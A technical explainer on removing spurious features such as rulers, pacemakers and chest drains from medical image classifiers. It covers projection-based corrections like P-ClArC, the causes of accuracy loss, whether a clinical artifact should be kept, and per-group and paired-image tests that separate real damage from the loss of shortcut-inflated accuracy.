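# The accuracy cost of removing spurious features from trained models

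## Removing a spurious feature and the ways it can cost accuracy

A spurious feature is a property of the data that tends to accompany the right answer without determining it. Machine-learning models readily learn such features, often because they are easier to detect than the properties that determine the answer. When developers notice a spurious feature, the natural repair is to remove it from the model, but the repaired model often scores lower than the original. Part of that drop may be accuracy the original would have lost anyway in deployment, and part may be damage from the repair, so the lower score alone is not enough to judge the repair.

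### The ruler beside the lesion

A classifier might label close-up photographs of skin lesions as "benign" or "melanoma". Dermatologists sometimes lay a ruler next to a lesion to show its size, so some photographs include one. If most of the training photographs with rulers show melanomas, the classifier can reduce its training error by treating a ruler as evidence of cancer.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested a market-approved melanoma classifier on images of 130 lesions (107 moles and 23 melanomas), both without a scale bar and with each of six digitally added scale bars. On the plain images, the classifier's specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly clears, was 87.9%. Four of the six scale bars lowered it to between 0% and 43.9%. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas the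 classifier catches, did not change significantly, so the scale bars mostly added false alarms.

The product's model and training data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check which diagnoses the rulers appeared with in its training set. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, therefore deliberately built a biased classifier. They took public images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), removed the benign lesions with rulers, duplicated the melanomas with rulers and trained on the result. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen benign lesion, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC was 0.999 on 130 plain test images and 0.831 when rulers were superimposed on the same lesions.

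In this example, the shape of the lesion is a core feature because it determines the correct answer. The ruler is a spurious feature, and it is also an artifact because a photograph can contain a ruler or lack one. The model's use of the ruler to classify the lesion is a shortcut. Whether a ruler is correlated with melanoma depends on the collection of images. Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *DermArtifactDB*, found ruler markings in 20.3% of 19,000 images from the ISIC-2019 collection and in none of the 200 images from a Portuguese one. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, report that earlier research had linked rulers to benign lesions, the opposite of the correlation assumed here.

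Combining class with the presence or absence of a ruler gives four groups: melanomas with and without a ruler, and benign lesions with and without one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), which compares five correction methods on scarce and heavily skewed data, defines groups this way. In the running example, benign lesions with rulers are the rarest group in training and the group where the shortcut fails. Average accuracy over all images can hide that failure, so developers also look at worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on images without the artifact.

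### Erasing a direction

A neural network processes an image in layers. The numbers it computes at a chosen layer, usually a late one, are the image's activations. They form a list *a*, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The layers after the chosen one turn the activations into a prediction and make up the head.

The artifact direction *v*, also called a concept activation vector (CAV), points from the activations of inputs without a ruler towards the activations of inputs with one. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, describe the usual method, which is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and take the vector perpendicular to its boundary. A more noise-resistant method divides the covariance between the activations and the ruler label by the variance of the label. For a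 yes/no label, this equals the average activation with a ruler minus the average without one. Delzer and Bender recommend using images from a single class, because rulers accompany melanomas in the training data and a difference of averages over both classes would also contain some of the difference between melanomas and moles.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, introduced a correction that uses this direction, Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals, and researchers use the name for models that rely on shortcuts.) The formula is

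h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

where *v* has length one and *z* is the mean activation of artifact-free inputs. It reads most easily from the right. The difference a − z is the displacement of an input from the average ruler-free input. Multiplying by vᵀ gives a single number, the distance that this displacement covers along the artifact direction. Multiplying by *v* turns the number back into a vector, and subtracting it moves the input back by exactly that distance. After the edit every input has the same position along *v*, the average ruler-free position, and everything at right angles to *v* stays as it was.

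In a hypothetical network with two activations, the first rises with the irregularity of the lesion's border and the second with the presence of a ruler. The head adds them and predicts melanoma when the sum exceeds 3. Let z be (1, 0) and v be (0, 1). A mole with a ruler has activations (1, 4), which sum to 5, so the head wrongly predicts melanoma. P-ClArC moves the mole to (1, 0), which sums to 1, and the prediction changes to benign. A melanoma with a ruler moves from (5, 4) to (5, 0), which sums to 5, so the prediction remains melanoma.

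The example works because it satisfies two assumptions that Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) state in *Reactive Model Correction*. Adding the artifact to an image must raise the activations along *v*, and every other concept must lie at right angles to *v*. If both hold, the activations of ruler-free images do not vary along *v*, so the edit does not change them.

### Three operations under one name

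People use "removal" for procedures that differ a good deal in what they change. The one that takes the least compute edits a frozen model by inserting the projection as an extra layer between the chosen layer and the head, leaving every learned weight as it is. Anders and colleagues describe this option alongside versions that act during training or fine-tuning. Switching off a single unit (one neuron or channel) also edits a frozen model. In either case, the head keeps the weights it learned when its input still contained information about the ruler.

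Developers can also edit the model and then refit the head on the edited activations. Delzer and Bender stress that only the layers after the projection should change. If the earlier layers change too, they may encode the ruler along a new direction that the projection does not cover, and the shortcut returns. Refitting is unnecessary when the ruler occurs in only one class, because the shortcut and the correct rule then lead to the same prediction on ruler-free images, and the projection makes every image resemble a ruler-free one. With other distributions of the ruler, the old head's decision boundary may be wrong even after the projection.

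Training a new model without the feature takes the most resources of any removal method. For tabular data it can mean deleting a column, and for photographs it can mean cropping or masking the ruler. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei instead added a second head that predicts from the activations whether a ruler is present, and trained the earlier layers to make this head perform badly. The best of their three variants raised the AUC on ruler images from 0.831 to 0.958 and kept it at 0.999 on plain images. So removing a feature can cause no visible loss in performance, although a test set this easy could hide a modest one.

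### Four causes of a lower score

Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy when the core features are too weak for the task. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a blurred photograph in which the background helps to identify the object. Similarly, if a photograph of a skin lesion is too blurred to show the border, and doctors use a ruler more often when a lesion worries them, then even the best possible classifier is more accurate if it uses the ruler. A better removal method can't recover that accuracy, but sharper photographs might, because they strengthen the core features.

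The edit may also alter core features, and the accuracy lost in this way is collateral damage. Features that occur together tend to get similar directions. In celebrity photographs, Erogullari and colleagues found overlapping directions for "beard" and "necktie", which both appear mostly in pictures of men, so an edit that removes one also suppresses part of the other. Suppose the estimated direction in the invented example is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). A melanoma without a ruler, at (5, 0), then moves to (3.56, −1.92). The head's sum drops from 5 to 1.64 and the model misses the cancer. Bareeva and colleagues measured this damage on ISIC-2019 after using P-ClArC against three artifacts: band-aids, skin markers and light reflections. The accuracy of ResNet18, a common image network, fell from 83.3% to 61.0% on clean images. Those images contained none of the artifacts, so an edit that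 worked as intended would have left them nearly unchanged. The drop occurred partly because some clean images with pale skin or white patches lie far along the "reflection" direction. Even an accurate direction can do harm when a task has several classes. The stripes of a hurdle are a spurious cue for horses, but a classifier needs stripes to recognise zebras. Bareeva and colleagues therefore propose a gated correction, which acts only on inputs that meet a condition such as the presence of the artifact.

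Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy by changing which solution training finds. When a model has more features than training examples, many settings of its weights fit the training data perfectly but give different predictions for inputs unlike any in that data. Training settles on one of these settings, and removing the feature changes which one. Either setting may be more accurate. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove for linear regression that removal can raise the error even when the core features fully determine the answer and remain intact. They also trained a small network to predict whether a celebrity wears lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy by about one point from 82%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both lipstick and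 earrings or neither, and rose for people who wore only one.

Finally, the shortcut may have inflated the old score. Delzer and Bender point out that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training set, so a model that exploits them looks better than it is. If 90% of the ruler photographs in a test set show melanomas, a model that answers "melanoma" whenever it detects a ruler gets 90% of them right. If the core features alone give 80% accuracy in both classes, removing the ruler feature lowers the score on these photographs by ten points. But at a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler and where 10% of lesions are melanomas, the original model is right 10% of the time and the corrected model is still right 80% of the time. The ten-point drop would be a real loss only if rulers kept the same correlation with melanoma wherever the model was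 used.

### Which causes apply to which operation

| Cause of the lower score | Editing a frozen model | Editing and refitting the head | Training a new model without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core features too weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Core features altered | Yes | Yes, in part repairable | Only if the method of removal touches them |
| Gaps in the data filled differently | No | Possible | Yes |
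| Old score inflated by the shortcut | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Weak core features and an inflated score depend on the data and the test set, so they apply to any operation that removes the ruler. The other two depend on what the operation changes.

Refitting the head only partly repairs the collateral damage. A new head can adjust its threshold to the shifted activations and put more weight on core information orthogonal to *v*. But the projection gives every input the same value along *v*, so no head can recover a difference between melanomas and moles that existed only along *v*.

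Retraining can harm core features even though it involves no projection. Deleting a separate column from a table leaves the other columns intact, but cropping a photograph can lose important information if done carelessly. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei cite earlier work in which cropping out surgical ink required an experienced dermatologist for this reason. Training the activations to carry no trace of the ruler similarly risks harming any core feature that correlates with rulers. Khani and Liang name learned representations of this kind as a typical source of this damage.

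A frozen model learns nothing new after the edit, so it cannot change how it fills gaps in the data. A refitted head does learn again, sometimes from few examples, and it is usually a linear model, the kind to which Khani and Liang's proof applies. The effect could plausibly extend to refitted heads, but their experiments do not test this because they compare models trained from scratch.

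## Deciding whether a medical artifact should be removed

A spurious feature can still be evidence for the diagnosis. Doctors put most medical artifacts into an image for a reason, often related to how ill the patient is. Removing the artifact's influence on a model then discards real information along with the shortcut. The value of that information depends on whether the artifact accompanies the diagnosis because of the disease itself, its treatment, a clinician's suspicion or the habits of one hospital. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) advise developers to establish the causal relationship between images and their labels before choosing data and training methods, and the same advice applies to choosing what to remove.

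In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) distinguish artifacts with no medical content, such as a scanner's watermark, from artifacts that have medical meaning but no causal effect on the outcome, such as a dermatologist's skin marker. They count both as spurious and leave it to medical experts to decide which ones a model should unlearn.

### Pacemakers and enlarged hearts

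On a chest X-ray, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) appears as a wide shadow, and a pacemaker appears as a small metal case with wires. Pahde and colleagues note that in CheXpert, a public collection of about 224,000 chest X-rays, pacemakers are more common among patients with cardiomegaly than among healthy patients. Conditions that enlarge the heart often disturb its rhythm too, and surgeons implant pacemakers to correct it. A pacemaker is therefore evidence of heart disease, although many people who have one have a heart of normal size.

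Models readily learn the association between pacemakers and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). *PRISM* (2025) describes an image generator that redraws a chest X-ray as it would look without a given disease. When the generator removed cardiomegaly, the pacemaker also disappeared, but stickers and tubes stayed. When it removed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) from an image that showed both diseases, the pacemaker stayed.

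In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect cardiomegaly on sets in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the sick patients had a pacemaker. The 50% set was balanced, so the pacemaker carried no information, and the network trained on it reached an AUC of about 0.73. The network from the 75% set reached 0.80 on test images with the same association and 0.71 on balanced ones. That loss of about 0.02 on balanced images is small enough to be noise, so the moderate association did little harm in this experiment. The network from the 100% set scored 0.98 on images with the same association but only 0.58 on balanced ones, because the perfect association stopped it from learning much about hearts.

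In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) studied 1,296 patients hospitalised with respiratory failure. They trained networks to diagnose heart failure from data in which a patient attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly, then tested them on data without that match. Training on data skewed by sex lowered the AUC from 0.81 to 0.66. The pacemaker was the only attribute whose skew did not lower the AUC, but only 9% of the patients had one and the error bars were wide, so this is weak evidence that skew in pacemakers is harmless.

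### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In a pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so a patient with a drain has usually already been diagnosed.

For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the errors of a well-known type of network trained on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) that the network missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. A collapsed lung is usually benign once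 treated but can be fatal if untreated, so the network performed worst on the patients who most needed it.

Patients with and without drains may differ in other ways, so a gap between the two groups does not prove that the drain caused it. Three later results make the drain the likely cause. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained on CheXpert instead and again found a higher AUC with drains (0.85) than without (0.77). None of their 300 comparison images without pneumothorax contained a drain, so in that test a drain always meant pneumothorax, and the gap is probably larger than it would be on a hospital ward. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models were more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the condition. Weng and colleagues digitally added or removed drains in the images,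 which changed the predicted probability by 0.13 on average in the network trained with a perfect association and by only 0.03 in the one trained on balanced data.

The most recent study, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), trained simple classifiers on the activations of MedCLIP, a medical model that learned from images and text. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without. Because the study also split the patients without pneumothorax by drain status, the drain cannot help to tell sick from healthy within the group that has drains. The small gap is therefore compatible with heavy reliance on drains.

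*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that ChestX-ray14 labels some images taken after treatment as positive for pneumothorax. If the lung has already re-expanded, the drain may be the only visible sign that matches the label, and a model that ignores drains will be marked wrong for a correct reading. The researchers therefore repeated their main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

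### Rulers, ink and band-aids on skin

In skin photographs, an artifact can reflect a clinician's suspicion, because a doctor who worries about a lesion has more reason to measure it or mark it in ink. Pahde and colleagues describe rulers and skin markers beside malignant lesions in the ISIC-2019 collection, which fits this explanation.

Band-aids have no such obvious explanation. In the same collection, the labelled ones appear only with ordinary moles. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, found none in the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The pattern suggests a habit of one or a few contributing clinics, and a melanoma under a band-aid elsewhere would be just as dangerous.

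Bissoto and colleagues marked seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 Atlas images, including rulers, ink, patches, hair and gel bubbles. Each artifact correlated only modestly with malignancy, yet networks still show bias. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that networks may add up many weak cues, or that the strongest cues may be differences in equipment that people cannot see. They think the second explanation is more likely. If they are right, deleting the ruler feature removes only the visible part of the bias, which is perhaps a small part.

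### One pacemaker, two hospitals

The numbers in this example are invented. Hospital A takes chest X-rays of 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 (10%) have cardiomegaly and 9,000 are healthy. A pacemaker appears in 120 of the sick patients (12%) and 270 of the healthy ones (3%). Of the 390 patients with a pacemaker, 120 are sick, so seeing a pacemaker raises the probability of disease from 10% to about 31%.

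Odds give the same answer and make it easier to add further evidence. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of disease are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a cue is its frequency among the sick divided by its frequency among the healthy, here 12/3 = 4. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%.

Now suppose that the heart shadow looks wide in 60% of sick and 10% of healthy patients, whether or not they have a pacemaker, and that the hospital orders an ultrasound scan for anyone whose probability of disease is at least 15%. A wide shadow has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability to 40%, while a normal shadow lowers it to 4.7%. A model that uses only the shadow therefore refers just the patients with a wide one and misses 400 sick people. If the model also uses the pacemaker, a patient with a normal shadow and a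 pacemaker has a 16.5% probability of disease and gets a scan.

At hospital B, 12% of both sick and healthy patients have a pacemaker, perhaps because the hospital runs a large clinic for rhythm disorders. The likelihood ratio there is 1, so a pacemaker leaves the probability of disease at 10%. A model trained at hospital A still multiplies the odds by 4 when a pacemaker is present.

| Invented hospital | Model uses | Sick patients scanned (of 1,000) | Healthy patients scanned (of 9,000) |
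|---|---|---|---|
| A (likelihood ratio 4) | Heart shadow | 600 | 900 |
| A (likelihood ratio 4) | Heart shadow and pacemaker | 648 | 1,143 |
| B (likelihood ratio 1) | Heart shadow | 600 | 900 |
| B (likelihood ratio 1) | Heart shadow and pacemaker | 648 | 1,872 |

Deleting the cue at hospital A means missing 48 more sick patients and sparing 243 healthy ones a scan, or about five scans avoided for each patient missed. Keeping it at hospital B finds 48 more sick patients but leads to 972 unnecessary scans, about 20 for each patient found. Hospital B could do as well by scanning the same number of randomly chosen patients with normal shadows.

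A developer who looked only at accuracy would think these effects were trivial. If the model classifies patients as "sick" or "healthy" with a 50% cut-off, deleting the cue lowers accuracy by 0.45 percentage points at hospital A, and keeping it lowers accuracy by 0.36 points at hospital B.

### Four questions in order

The first question is whether the artifact will be present when someone uses the model. Chest drains fail this test for a tool that finds collapsed lungs in an emergency department, because it receives X-rays taken before anyone has inserted a drain. They are uninformative for a tool that checks whether a treated lung has re-expanded, because nearly all of its images contain a drain. Ink on skin fails the test for a phone app that the public uses at home. A pacemaker usually passes, because surgeons may have implanted it years before the X-ray.

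A cue that is available in time must also have the same relationship to the diagnosis at every site. Jabbour and colleagues use this test to separate correlations that may be informative, such as the higher risk of pneumonia in older adults, from those that will mislead. Rulers fail it badly, because researchers have linked them to both benign and malignant lesions and not every collection contains them. Cues that come from a hospital's own routines are also suspect. Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes a toolkit for finding shortcuts, cites earlier work in which the scanner model strongly predicted hip-fracture labels. Such a link can also arise within one hospital. In the training images that Pedersen and colleagues took from PadChest, a collection from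 a hospital in Alicante, 0.6% of the X-rays from one manufacturer's machines showed a pneumothorax, compared with 0.08% from the other's. Staff may have sent sicker patients to one type of machine, but there is no reason to expect the same arrangement elsewhere.

Checking stability requires estimating the likelihood ratio at several sites, which takes artifact labels for healthy patients as well as sick ones. Such labels are scarce, and Pedersen and colleagues had to use automatic drain labels for ChestX-ray14 patients without pneumothorax. By their counts, drains appeared in 63% of the test images with pneumothorax and 46% of those without, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. This estimate is unreliable because three of five images they inspected contained a drain that the automatic label had missed.

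The decision also depends on what the cue adds to the doctor's own knowledge. A cardiologist normally knows that the patient has a pacemaker. If the model's output already includes the factor of 4 and the cardiologist applies it again, the odds at hospital A become 16 to 9, and the estimate is 64% instead of the correct 31%. The problem is worse with rulers and ink, because they can reflect the dermatologist's own suspicion, which the model's output then repeats as if it were a second opinion. A cue can be more useful in a system that sorts images before any doctor has seen the patient's records, because nobody else has supplied the information at that stage.

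The last consideration is which patients the model misdiagnoses when it uses the cue. Patients without the artifact can be at greater risk than patients with it, and the size of the risk depends on how common the artifact is among the sick. With the pacemaker figures from hospital A, the absence of a pacemaker multiplies the odds of disease by 0.88/0.97, or 0.91, so a patient whose heart shadow alone gives a probability of 50% drops to 48%. Drains are far more common among the sick than pacemakers are. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured a rate of 80%. If 5% of other patients have a drain, the absence of one multiplies the odds by 0.21, and a patient with an untreated collapsed lung drops from 50% to 17%.

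### Testing for harm to particular patients

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to answer the last question when the cue has a legitimate link to the disease. Their example is age, which affects the risk of many illnesses. They call the use of age a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair, meaning that its error rates differ more between ages, without considerably improving performance.

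To test for this, the researchers attached a second head that predicts the patient's age and varied how strongly its training signal pushed the earlier layers to store or discard age information. This produced 125 versions of the model for pleural effusion. If the versions that store more age information are also less fair, the model is using age as a shortcut. In the original X-ray data, the rank correlation between age information and unfairness was weak (0.22). It rose to 0.67 when they skewed the data so that patients with effusion were on average 11 years older than the rest. When ages were matched, there was no significant correlation.

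One skin-disease model was worse at detecting acne in older patients. It showed the usual signs of using age as a shortcut, since patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others and the model strongly encoded age. But changing the amount of age information in the model did not systematically change the unfairness, so removing it would probably not have helped older patients. The cause may have been something else, such as acne looking different in older patients or too few examples.

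Developers could in principle replace the age head with one that predicts pacemakers, but Brown and colleagues tried only age and race. The test can detect a shortcut but doesn't measure how much damage it does, and it can mislead when some groups of patients are small. This could easily be a problem for pacemakers, since 9% of patients had them in the study by Jabbour and colleagues.

### The case for keeping and the case for removing

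Doctors often use context, and removing it can make a model worse. For example, Brown and colleagues point out that melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin, so ignoring skin tone may lower clinical performance. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that the skin around a lesion may also be useful, and one of their experiments gives this some support. When they replaced everything outside the lesion with the average training image, the AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.815 on ISIC images, and from 0.835 to 0.771 when they trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas. The drop on the Atlas suggests that the surroundings contain more than quirks of the ISIC collection. However, the two collections may share some quirks, and part of the drop may come from imperfect lesion outlines, since a segmentation model produced the ones for the Atlas.

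Removing an artifact can also weaken features the model should keep. In *PRISM*, a pacemaker disappeared along with the enlarged heart, which suggests that a model can closely associate the two. Editing the model to remove the pacemaker feature might then make it less accurate at assessing heart size.

One reason to remove an artifact is that a doctor can add a missing cue by hand but can't easily subtract one from a model's output. A cardiologist can combine an estimate that ignores pacemakers with the patient's history, but doesn't know what went into an estimate that uses them. The drain cue also helps patients who have already been treated and harms those who haven't. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a model that relies on such a cue could win regulatory approval on its good overall score and then harm patients.

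A developer can reconcile the two positions by removing the cue from the image model and supplying it as a separate input. In the invented example, hospital A would multiply the odds by 4 for a pacemaker and hospital B by 1, each using a ratio measured on its own patients. This keeps the 48 extra diagnoses at A and avoids the 972 wasted scans at B. It works only if the hospitals record pacemakers reliably and the image model no longer uses them, because otherwise the model's use of the cue would be added to the hospital's adjustment and the cue would count twice.

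A diagnostic model should not use drains, band-aids or rulers. Doctors insert a drain after they have found a collapsed lung, so it can't help them find one, and what band-aids and rulers indicate varies between image collections. Pacemakers are the only one of these artifacts with a serious case for keeping them, and only in places where someone has checked the ratio.

Removing an artifact does not guarantee a better model. Suppressing the drain feature does not teach a network to recognise a small collapse, and Pahde and colleagues caution that such corrections may make a model unlearn an invalid strategy without teaching it a valid one. Bissoto and colleagues tested removal on "trap sets", in which artifacts point towards one diagnosis in training and the opposite one in testing. Like Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, they trained the network to make its artifact predictors fail. A small network's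 AUC rose from 0.447 to 0.514 on the trap test, which is still no better than guessing, and from 0.658 to 0.682 on photographs from the Atlas taken with an ordinary camera. Trap sets deliberately exaggerate the correlations, so the first result is harsher than practice would be, but the second shows that even a justified removal may gain little.

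## Separating real damage from the loss of shortcut-inflated accuracy

When test accuracy falls after a developer removes an artifact, the correction may have damaged core features, or the model may have lost only the accuracy it gained from the shortcut. Ordinary test accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because the test images usually contain the same correlation as the training images.

### A better model with a lower score

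A hypothetical test set contains 1,000 skin photographs. In 900, the ruler agrees with the class, meaning the photograph shows a melanoma with a ruler or a benign lesion without one. In the other 100, the ruler conflicts with the class.

| Part of the test set | Images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler agrees with the class | 900 | 864 (96%) | 810 (90%) |
| Ruler conflicts with the class | 100 | 50 (50%) | 80 (80%) |
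| All images | 1,000 | 914 (91.4%) | 890 (89.0%) |
| Average of the two parts, equally weighted | | 73% | 85% |

The correction causes 54 more errors where the ruler agrees with the class and 30 fewer where it conflicts, so the overall score falls by 2.4 points, while the equally weighted average of the two groups rises by 12. The overall score applies to a clinic where the ruler agrees with the class in 90% of photographs, and the average to one where it agrees in half. The corrected model gains 30 points on the conflicting photographs and loses 6 on the others, so it is more accurate wherever the ruler agrees with the class in fewer than 30/(30 + 6), or 83%, of photographs.

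Validation accuracy can be much higher than average accuracy across groups. One network that Delzer and Bender trained on heavily skewed data got 97.5% of its validation images right but averaged only 49.7% across the four groups, and it got every image in the worst group wrong. A corrected model with 80% accuracy in every group would score 17.5 points lower on the same validation images but would be a far better classifier.

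The rise from 73% to 85% doesn't show that the correction was harmless, though. Judging by the table alone, the six points lost where the ruler agrees with the class could be shortcut-inflated accuracy, real damage or both.

### Why artifact-free images are not a neutral test

Clean accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of damage, because a missing ruler can also be a cue. If 98% of melanomas in the training data have a ruler and 98% of benign lesions lack one, as in the most skewed sets that Delzer and Bender built, the absence of a ruler identifies the class as reliably as its presence. The uncorrected model then leans towards "benign" on every ruler-free photograph, which raises its accuracy on ruler-free benign lesions and lowers it on ruler-free melanomas.

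Suppose a clean test set has 800 benign lesions and 200 melanomas, and the core features alone give 85% accuracy in both classes. The uncorrected model, which leans toward predicting benign, gets 97% of the benign lesions and 61% of the melanomas right, for 898 correct out of 1,000. A retrained model that ignores rulers gets 850 right. Clean accuracy has fallen by 4.8 points, although the core features work as well as before. Averaged over the two classes, accuracy has risen from 79% to 85%.

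Developers should report clean accuracy for each class. The AUC among ruler-free images also helps, because it depends only on how the model ranks them. If the missing ruler lowers the melanoma score of every image by about the same amount, the ranking barely changes, so a fall in this AUC after the correction suggests that the correction damaged the model.

By contrast, P-ClArC with the old head should leave predictions on ruler-free images almost unchanged, including the head's lean toward benign. A fall in accuracy on those images, like the one Bareeva and colleagues measured, is therefore good evidence of an unintended change. But the projection also makes the head treat melanomas with a ruler as if they had none. In the invented example, it would catch only about 61% of melanomas with a ruler, the same rate as for those without, and this loss would not show up in accuracy on ruler-free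 images.

### Accuracy in each group

The first step is to measure accuracy in each of the four groups, before and after the correction, on images that the model did not train on. Unseen images are necessary because networks can memorise rare groups. The network with 97.5% validation accuracy classified every training image correctly, including the few that conflicted with the shortcut.

The most useful comparison is between the two classes among images with the same artifact status. If every photograph contains a ruler, the ruler cannot help a model tell melanomas from benign lesions. It can only push all the predictions towards "melanoma". Removing that push should lower accuracy on melanomas and raise it on benign lesions. If accuracy among ruler images goes from 98% to 88% on melanomas and from 45% to 80% on benign lesions, losing the shortcut is enough to explain the change. If it goes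 from 98% to 88% on melanomas and from 85% to 78% on benign lesions, both classes got worse, and the correction has probably damaged core features.

### The same image with and without the artifact

Groups of images differ in more than the artifact, since doctors may measure the lesions that worry them most. Comparing versions of the same image with and without the artifact removes this difference. Winkler and colleagues made such pairs by adding scale bars to photographs of 130 lesions. A developer can run both versions through the model before and after the correction. If the gap between the model's outputs for the two versions was large and is now close to zero, the shortcut is gone. If a gap remains, the correction missed part of the artifact's influence, perhaps because the network also encodes the artifact along another direction.

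Pahde and colleagues used a version of this test that compares accuracy on clean images with accuracy after inserting the artifact into images of every class. They trained a network on ISIC photographs in which some melanoma images had an artificial black border, like the view through a microscope. After a gated correction, the network classified 87% of clean images correctly but only 60% of images with the border. It therefore still depended on the artifact, which could not be seen from its clean accuracy alone.

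It is better to record the model's score than only its predicted class. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) defines the effect of a cue as

Δ = z_c(x) − z_c(x without the cue)

where *c* is the class that the model predicts for the original image *x*, and z_c is the model's score for that class before conversion to a probability. The predicted class need not change. In the two-activation network from the first section, a melanoma with a ruler scored 9 and the same melanoma without it scored 5. Both are above the threshold of 3, so the prediction stays "melanoma", but the ruler contributed 4 points.

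The test can mislead if the edited images are flawed. A pasted ruler can cover part of the lesion, and an image generator can change features other than the intended one. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator with a separate control for each of seven features that dermatologists score. Turning up the control for pigmentation raised a second network's reading of pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and its reading of another feature, a blue-whitish veil, by 7.2. A classifier that responds to such an image may therefore be responding to the veil rather than the pigmentation.

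Rahman and colleagues also checked their test on known answers. They trained 16 classifiers to detect one chosen feature each, using images matched on the other six, and the test identified the right feature every time. They then trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, which carry no information about melanoma, and even these gave statistically significant responses to the edits. The two kinds of classifier differed in the size of the response relative to the spread of each classifier's scores. A significant response is therefore weak evidence unless it is also larger, relative to that spread, than the responses of classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

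A developer can do the same for rulers by training one network on data where the ruler always predicts the class and another on shuffled labels. The paired test should give a large effect for the first network and a small one for the second. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which presents a method for finding the concepts a network relies on, includes another check. It audits a network whose training images never contained a timestamp, using audit images in which the timestamp often appears together with an artifact that the network did learn. Any reliance on the timestamp that the method reports must therefore come from the correlation in the audit images.

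### Removing a random direction

Projection moves activations to positions that may not have occurred in the head's training, which could reduce accuracy regardless of the direction removed. The usual control is to remove a random direction in the same way at the same layer. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which removes linguistic properties from a language model's activations to test whether its predictions depend on them, includes such a control.

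*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested an older method that removes one direction after another until a simple classifier can no longer detect the property. In two of three cases, random projections, used as a control, hurt the main task more than that method did, so we can infer little about the property from the accuracy lost in those cases. With two more precise methods, random projections never did more harm than the targeted removal.

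Removing a random direction is a weak baseline for a correction that removes only one direction. In a layer with *d* activations, a random direction accounts for 1/d of the total variance on average. For 512 activations that is about 0.2%, so removing it should hardly matter, and removing almost any meaningful direction will look harmful by comparison. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tested ten random directions for each of 472 pairings of a concept with a language model. Removing the concept's own direction reduced the separation between inputs with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by roughly the 1/d expected by chance. The paper acknowledges that this baseline mainly reflects the number of dimensions.

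*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a fairer control, a random erasure that removes about as much of the activations' energy as the targeted edit. If the artifact direction carries 10% of the variance in a layer of 512 activations, a developer could match it by removing about 51 random directions. In one of the paper's tasks, accuracy started at 96.3%, which left no room to detect a drop. Photographs that the model classifies almost perfectly are a poor choice for the same reason.

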